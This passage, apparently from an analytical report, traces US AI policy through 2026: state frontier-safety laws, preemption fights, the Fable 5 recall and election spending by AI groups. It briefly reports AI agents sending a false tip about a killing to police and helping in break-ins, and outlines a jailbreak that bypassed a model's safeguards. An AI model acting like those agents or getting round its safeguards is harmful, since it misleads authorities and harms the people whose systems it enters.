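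By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled in favor of the task force. That month the Justice Department created another AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### What California, New York and Illinois passed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener based it on the advice of experts Newsom had convened after the veto. They recommended transparency over liability, so SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no outside audits. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The plan must cover models that escape their developer's control,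 a danger that CAISI's mandate had omitted. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who report dangers.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in early 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

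| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
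| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The amendments removed the only provision in either law that could have kept a model off the market. They also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers; California has no such office. Trump's order may have made Hochul more cautious, but the industry had lobbied against the bill since the summer, and the amendments closely follow SB 53. She presented the result as a common standard for the two leading technology states, which also weakened the complaint that state laws form a patchwork.

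Illinois added a third frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026, after the order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that spring, though Schruers's association had asked him to veto it.

Federal pressure seems to have worked better on Republicans. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed making AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill, and Fiefia withdrew it in 2026, though he plans to bring it back in the next session. A president has more influence over state legislators who share his voters than over Hochul, and his opposition might have increased support for the same bill in a Democratic state.

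### The price of sixty votes

The White House sent Congress a nonbinding legislative framework on 20 March 2026, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026)). Blackburn had published her own draft, the "Trump America AI Act", two days earlier. Its priorities were broadly those of the White House, although it differed on copyright and developers' liability, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Her support for preemption as part of a wider law was consistent with her position in 2025, when she objected to blocking state laws before Congress protected children online.

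Her draft shows that the coalition of July 2025 could split. Many of its members wanted to protect state laws on children, artists and fraud, and a bill that spares those laws might satisfy them while still overriding SB 53. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he opposes broad preemption. The safety camp can therefore rely less on the populists to defend its state laws than the 99 to 1 vote suggests.

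Outside a budget bill, preemption needed 60 Senate votes, including those of at least seven Democratic or independent senators, and Democrats wanted federal duties on developers in return. Dean Ball had proposed such a trade in 2025, and Leicht had urged both camps to accept it. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would block state laws on how companies build models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. A safety group quickly complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

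They divided the draft into smaller bills. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the largest models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. According to Trahan's office, it would replace the frontier laws of all three states (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The independent reviews go further than SB 53. Accelerationists had asked for preemption to escape such duties, but the leading bill would impose them nationwide in place of the state laws.

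A president allied with AI accelerationists can sue a state, delay its grants and press legislators of his own party. Those powers probably influenced decisions in Utah and, to some extent, Colorado, but they cannot give companies a dependable exemption from state law, because a later president could drop the lawsuits and restore the grants. Trump kept pressing for preemption after much of his base had rejected it, which counts against the expectation that an administration will abandon a movement when its own coalition objects. But he never made Republican senators put preemption ahead of their voters' wishes, and he gave up the preemption clause in July 2025 to save his tax bill.

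State officials also pressed for regulation. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive federal AI framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026)). After Democrats won both chambers that November, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws.

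## How the security scares of 2026 divided the administration

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The model gave some of Trump's officials a reason to want AI regulation while Congress and the states were arguing over who should regulate it. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a month earlier.

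### What Mythos could do

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The institute also had the model attack a simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps to capture completely. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

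With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders or security monitoring, so the test is better evidence of the danger to a neglected hospital network than to a large bank.

Anthropic shared the model with the US government and, through Project Glasswing, with companies whose software much of the internet and the financial system depends on. This was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from adding more companies, on national security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in the British institute's tests, but officials examined the growth of its access programme less closely. The administration was thus already deciding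 who could use one company's model, without a written rule for doing so.

The administration also wanted to use the model itself. By early May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### The 90-day plan

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing AI models before their release. A working group of executives and officials would design the process. Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), an AFP report, called this a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off approach, and Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described the proposed reviews as modelled on Britain's. Some officials wanted the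 government to have first access to each model but no power to block its release.

In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

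The draft that reached the president was much milder than Hassett's idea. It would have let developers volunteer their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording, and they disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves. The draft gave a leading role in finding and fixing vulnerabilities to the Treasury, whose secretary, Scott Bessent, had run much of the response to Mythos. An industry source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked what expertise the Treasury had. The department has some claim to the role because banks are an obvious target for hackers, but it does not usually look for software flaws.

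Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. He called off the ceremony a few hours before, when some of them were already travelling to Washington. Sacks had attended briefings that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose the plan. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the final hours. Semafor reported that the campaign against the order succeeded partly because it had the sympathy of accelerationists on Vance's staff and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett ran.

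Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source told Axios more bluntly that the president "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". But Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the order, so the industry itself was divided. Trump sided with Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with those two.

The decision put Trump at odds with many of his supporters. That week more than 60 loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters published the next day, 79% favoured government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and few people tell pollsters they oppose safety checks. But Kahn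 notes that other polls also found most Republicans fearful of what AI would do to jobs, education and children.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a smaller version 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a voluntary process in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, sets a threshold with classified tests of models' hacking skills. Its director decides which models exceed the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
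2. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. Developers and officials together choose the partners who will get the model early, in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days, until 1 August, to design all this. The Treasury was also to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate searches for software flaws and share fixes.

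Sacks and his allies got the review period cut by two thirds. By his estimate of the American lead over China, a 30-day wait would use up at most a sixth of that lead. Ordinary customers could still wait longer, because the period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later.

Trump also added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This addressed Sacks's first objection better than his second, because a later president could easily delete the clause.

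Biden's 2023 order required developers to give officials reports about their models. Trump's order lets officials run their own tests on a model, but only if the developer agrees. Its process also covers only hacking, whereas Biden's reporting rule extended to biological weapons and models that evade human control.

### What became of CAISI

On paper, the order demoted CAISI. Commerce had only a consulting role in the new process, through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The case for putting the NSA in charge was that people who break into foreign military networks for a living are better able to judge whether a model can do it. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced hacking expertise found elsewhere in the government.

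CAISI remained important because the companies already worked with it. Frontier developers were voluntarily sharing their models with it before the order, and Anthropic describes nearly two years of pre-release testing with government partners. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi 2026) reported that the Commerce Department was managing voluntary reviews and had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce thus ended up running work that the order had given mainly to others.

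These reviews are broader than the 2024 agreements, which did not include Google. CAISI became far more useful to Anthropic in June, when another part of the Commerce Department took two of the company's models off the market.

### The directive against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, for the general public, was the same model with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

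Three days later, at 5:21pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an AP report, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI.

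The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks argued on X the next day that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who defeated the guardrails would have Mythos. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. Officials also thought Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

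Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic later tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that several less capable ones could identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. No one had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

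The company ran those tests itself, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Commerce did not publish the evidence behind its decision. A worldwide recall looks excessive if weaker models that were still on sale could do the same things. Demanding a repair was reasonable, though, because Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 depended on the safeguards working.

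### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, and Lutnick spoke regularly with the company. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days offline.

In exchange, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their judgement of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the recall. Unless they reached it only after 12 June, CAISI's opinion counted for little that day.

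Lutnick's letter, as reported by DW, attached three conditions. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic later offered government testers early access to its models, staff to work alongside them and a share of its computing power. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

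OpenAI met similar pressure without a public fight. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to partners it had disclosed to the government. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling this a "short-term step" until a repeatable process was ready. OpenAI had also complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. For a few weeks that summer, the two leading American developers needed official goodwill to sell their best models, though Trump had signed an order on 2 June disclaiming mandatory licences.

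### Why an accelerationist government went further than Biden

Biden's administration never forced a released model off the market. The table compares its main measures with Trump's.

| Measure | What developers had to do | Compulsory? | Could it keep a released model from users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report training plans, security and test results | Yes | No |
| Biden's diffusion rule, January 2025 | Get a licence to send some models' weights abroad | Yes, but Trump's Commerce Department did not enforce it | No |
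| Trump's order, June 2026 | Give agencies a model up to 30 days before trusted partners | No | No |
| Lutnick's directive, June 2026 | Get a licence before any foreign person used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who has a model's weights, or parameters, can run the model. Fable 5's customers never receive the weights, because the model stays on a company's servers and sends back only its answers. Commerce had told industry in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which implies that the department lacked that power. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a section of a 2018 law on emerging technologies that Commerce had never used. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's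 authority. The directive's quick withdrawal probably left the court little to decide.

The anti-licensing clause in Trump's order did not stop Lutnick. It limits only the voluntary framework, and a later section preserves departments' existing legal powers.

The administration used such a drastic power partly because it lacked a milder one. It had ended the compulsory survey under which Commerce could demand test results, and the new voluntary framework was still seven weeks from its deadline. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may be left with only private, one-off orders. This is persuasive up to a point, but Biden's survey would not have let officials block a model either, so his administration might have tried the same thing in the same position.

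The Biden administration was never in that position, because no model available at the time could do what Mythos did. A comparison of the two presidents' use of power is therefore weaker evidence of their attitudes than it seems.

The directive also fits part of the accelerationists' own case. Basu describes the doctrine Sacks built as treating China, not catastrophic risk, as the overriding threat. On that view, keeping a hacking tool from Chinese intelligence is part of winning the race. But a ban that covered British banks and Anthropic's foreign staff was much broader than that aim required. By then the same department had also approved sales of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which is hard to explain by fear of China alone.

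Finally, officials may have been harder on Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. They treated Mythos more strictly than GPT-5.5 in the spring, and they gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request. But Fable 5 was reportedly approved before its release, and Lutnick gave way quickly. Timing could also explain why one company got an order and the other a request, since Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Hostility probably made officials less patient with Anthropic, but Amazon's report is enough to explain why they acted that week.

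In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is fair, clear and set out in law. It objected mainly to the administration using that power without such a process, which the administration had refused to create.

### "Hoax", accord and czar

By September the administration's public stance had returned close to its January 2025 position. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic triggered the shift, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development. Trump responded in a call to the *All-In* summit that fears of catastrophe were a "hoax". He then posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose".

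Trump did not dispute any technical claim, so the remark is more useful as evidence of his politics. It also fit poorly with his government's conduct, since Lutnick had recalled a model in June over a danger he considered real. Someone could defend both positions by separating hackers who misuse AI from AI that escapes control and calling only the second a hoax, but Trump did not make that distinction in the remarks.

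On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a 308-word voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their systems can do, teams to run the controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz (2026). Trump called the accord "almost a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

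The companies had also made voluntary commitments under Biden. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said those commitments included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Their comments appear in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, an AP report in the Los Angeles Times that also describes investors in San Francisco welcoming the government's restraint.

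Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief, defended the approach to Curi. He and other officials argue that outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. A company that tells investors its systems are under control, when its auditor has told the board otherwise, risks lawsuits and penalties for misleading them. That gives an auditor's report some force without a new statute. But securities law protects shareholders from deception, so it does not stop a company from honestly disclosing a danger and releasing the model anyway, and it offers nothing to a hospital whose network an AI agent has damaged.

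Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, experience that suits a policy relying on auditors and boards. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, an NPR report, lists Kupor, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and the trade commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, among the members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Bessent. The group has 120 days to make recommendations, so they should arrive in February 2027.

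In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) had already judged the plan for a czar to be an attempt to smooth over bad publicity. The name "superintelligence" supports her reading. It was the safety camp's word for a system far beyond human ability, and Trump adopted it as a brand for the whole technology. He posted that anyone who did not use his term would be treated by the White House as "THE ENEMY!"

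When the force began work in mid-October, however, it told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That month, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website, the White House called notification "not optional", though no federal statute written for AI companies required it. Officials did have leverage over Anthropic, since Lutnick could bring back the June controls if he decided the company had broken its promises.

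The accord gained dates on 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report of a White House statement, gives two deadlines:

- **31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls.
- **31 January 2027:** have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies "will aim" for the independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

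The statement mentions no penalty for missing either date and does not specify who will see the auditors' findings. More surprisingly, the controls are to monitor the "alignment" of models and make sure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". This is the safety camp's vocabulary and close to its central worry, and the president had called such worries a hoax less than three months earlier. After a year in which companies had disclosed that their own agents played a part in several break-ins, officials could no longer treat the subject as science fiction.

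### The factions and what each wants

Bessent and Wiles are the officials most open to oversight. Both worked behind the scenes to encourage limited measures, including the voluntary reviews, that fall well short of Hassett's licensing idea or a new regulator. Wiles's rebuke of Hassett in May is consistent with this, since she can favour reviewing models and still oppose a government veto over them. Their opponents are Michael and Sacks, an outside adviser. Both fear that slower development or new rules would weaken competition among frontier companies.

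Lutnick belongs to neither group. In 2025 he complained about regulation "under the guise of national security", but he then used national security law against an AI company more aggressively than any of his predecessors had. His department also has a stake in the outcome, because it runs both CAISI and the export controls. The intelligence agencies lost the day-to-day reviews to Commerce, but they now have Clayton in charge of the task force. He calls AI a national security issue and rejects a pause, arguing that other countries would keep going.

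Kupor argues that any fixed law would soon be obsolete. He thinks the group may divide AI regulation among existing agencies, which would give every faction some control. He told Curi there was "no daylight" between Trump and his officials on the need to win the AI race. They probably do agree on this, which is why the same argument about China could support both a recall in June and a promise of restraint in September.

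### A security exception

The measures of 2026 are better described as a security exception than as a change of doctrine. Officials justified the binding measures by citing hacking and foreign intelligence, and they lifted the one order that hurt a company after the company made a technical repair. They did not extend the June process to biological weapons, jobs or harm to children, the subjects on which much of Trump's base wanted action. Trump also refused to make any of the measures law. If the doctrine had changed, the administration would probably have asked Congress for the power to test models or stop their release, which would have bound Musk's company as firmly as Anthropic.

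The exception is large, though. Before Mythos, the government got early access to a model only if its developer had agreed to a test with CAISI. By the autumn the three leading developers were submitting models for review, and each had seen what happened to Anthropic. The reviews are voluntary, but after June a company had reason to expect that refusing one would make a recall more likely.

Movement theory predicted that the administration would support the accelerationists only while this suited its coalition. The test came in May, when polls showed that most Republican voters wanted testing but a few rich supporters did not, and Trump postponed the order. He accepted a weaker version within two weeks, so the pressure had some effect. The pressure moved him much further where officials could describe the danger as a foreign attack. By early December, he had responded to the safety camp's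 broader fear, that companies may lose control of what they build, with voluntary deadlines and a report due in February.

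## How the safety camp mobilised in response

Under Biden, the safety camp relied on experts with access to officials and rarely appealed to the public. Movement theory predicts that such a camp will grow after losing its ally and take its case to arenas the ally does not control. Both happened after January 2025. The timing suggests, though, that the attempt to ban state AI laws mobilised the camp more than the revocation of Biden's AI order did, and that the behaviour of AI systems in 2026 also contributed substantially.

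### From private advice to public campaigns

The camp had avoided publicity partly because many of its members feared that talking openly about superintelligence would start a race to build it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject did help inspire the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. By about 2024 some insiders regretted the approach. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, the most common complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

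Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of the best-known people warning of human extinction from AI, had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley office. In March Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The organiser had taken part in the Frame Fellowship, a new eight-week programme that teaches video creators to explain AI risk. The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, very few for San Francisco.

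Anton Leicht thinks the safety camp should not try to build a mass movement. He argues that its best assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. He also expects that a coalition formed around children's safety and data centres would drop catastrophic risk when a law was being written. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replied that Congress will legislate anyway and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. A 2025 poll supports parts of both arguments. Extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, so the camp needs allies, and those allies will have other priorities.

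Campaigning in public also carried a risk of violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

### What the camp was responding to

The camp's large political organisations date from late 2025, most of a year after it lost the White House. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of a Politico investigation, puts the turning point in May 2025, when the House passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed it, but in August the industry's allies launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by about $100 million. They copied the model from the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat candidates who wanted to regulate it. Andreessen,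 Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the network's main donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, then founded Public First to support candidates who want AI regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Smaller groups followed, including You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Guardrails Alliance, which the organiser Shaunna Thomas started in June 2026 to oppose candidates close to the AI industry.

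This sequence supports a modified form of the theory. The safety camp built its campaign organisation after Trump's allies tried to stop it from pursuing regulation in the states and then raised money to punish legislators who resisted, not simply because it had lost a friendly president.

Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, gave a less flattering explanation in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), saying that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic's share of Public First Action's income supports this explanation. The company barred the use of its gifts for elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), but a restricted gift still frees other donors' money for campaigns. White's explanation does not cover Larsen's group or Guardrails Alliance, which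 object to the industry's influence in general. The camp is still vulnerable, because half of its largest budget comes from one company that could stop giving.

Alarm about AI itself is harder to separate from the loss of an ally. In July 2026 employees in the industry published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September and called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees and chief executives had the same access to their own companies whoever was president, so their appeals are better evidence of worry about the models than of a political backlash. Trump's policy may still have affected the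 form the appeals took, because a company that wants its competitors to slow down has to ask them when no regulator can order it.

The same appeals exposed a disagreement about strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* describes a debate between people who want developers to stop advancing AI and people who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. The protesters outside Anthropic's office wanted developers to stop, while Anthropic's strategy depends on the most responsible developers staying ahead.

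### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan's safely Democratic 12th district. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. He was far from the front of the field, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attention helped him. An early advertisement, echoing Sacks's theory of a funded doomer network, claimed that groups "funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* called this inaccurate. People associated with effective altruism had given to Bores, and Bankman-Fried had given to effective altruist groups before his arrest.

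Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Three other AI groups spent nearly $19 million to support him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and Public First supplied about $15 million of that. He finished a close second in June.

The AI industry targeted Bores and he lost, which may deter other legislators from sponsoring safety bills. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the industry did not gain an ally in the seat. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one, so the race did not show that safety money wins elections either. Nobody can know how he would have done if both sides had ignored him.

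After the primary, objections from OpenAI employees led Brockman to withdraw a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October.

### Why the win rates mislead

Both networks claimed success in November. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won (59%). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85%), with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the totals.

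Federal filings give much lower figures. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted spending for or against federal candidates up to 6 November and found $27.9 million from industry-friendly groups and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. The networks' own totals probably include money these filings leave out, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future put into Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida.

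Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 won. That win rate reveals little about the effect of its spending unless one knows how likely the candidates were to win without help. A network that backed 40 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning and eight who each had a 25% chance should expect about 41 wins (39.2 plus two), even if its money changed no votes.

The real odds are unknown, but the network's choices resemble the example. It spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Texas Republicans whom Trump had endorsed. Both won without the runoff that Texas holds when nobody gets a majority, so Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that neither race had been close. Sledge calculated in late October that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Public First's record before November had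 a similar weakness. By July it had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office posted.

A group that wants access has reason to support likely winners, because grateful members of Congress are useful whether or not they needed the money. But gratitude doesn't guarantee agreement. Donalds won in Florida and then supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Still, the industry needs less from the politicians it supports than the safety camp does, since stopping a bill is much easier than passing one.

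### The contested races

Competitive races are a better test. The table shows the main ones where AI groups spent money. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*; Stan, UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*; and Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Some of the money went into primaries for these seats.

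| Race | Industry side | Regulation side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Over $1 million against Flint | Flint lost to a Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) won |
| Florida, 25th district | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | – | Moskowitz won |
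| Colorado, 8th district | – | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D); $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts beat an independent |
| California, 34th district | – | Over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez (D); $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres | Gonzalez-Torres won |

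Leading the Future lost its biggest general-election bet, in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Its network did worse in close races than its overall win rate suggests. But Democrats won every race in the table between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever side the AI money was on. Both Graham, backed by industry money, and Marques, backed by safety money, lost. Leading the Future lost these races mainly because it had backed Republicans in a bad year for the party.

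The populist groups' perfect records need the same caution. Gage reports that all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets lost, as did all six targets of Tomorrow Together, another group that wants limits on AI and data centres. Groups that opposed Republicans in 2026 were likely to be on the winning side anyway. The swing against Republicans cannot explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democratic incumbent, so his race is the best evidence in the table that campaigning against the industry can move votes. But it is only one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

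White's headline result is that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. That result does not measure a defeat for accelerationists, because she combines the crypto industry's money with that of both AI camps. She counts the race of Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI law, among those this money won.

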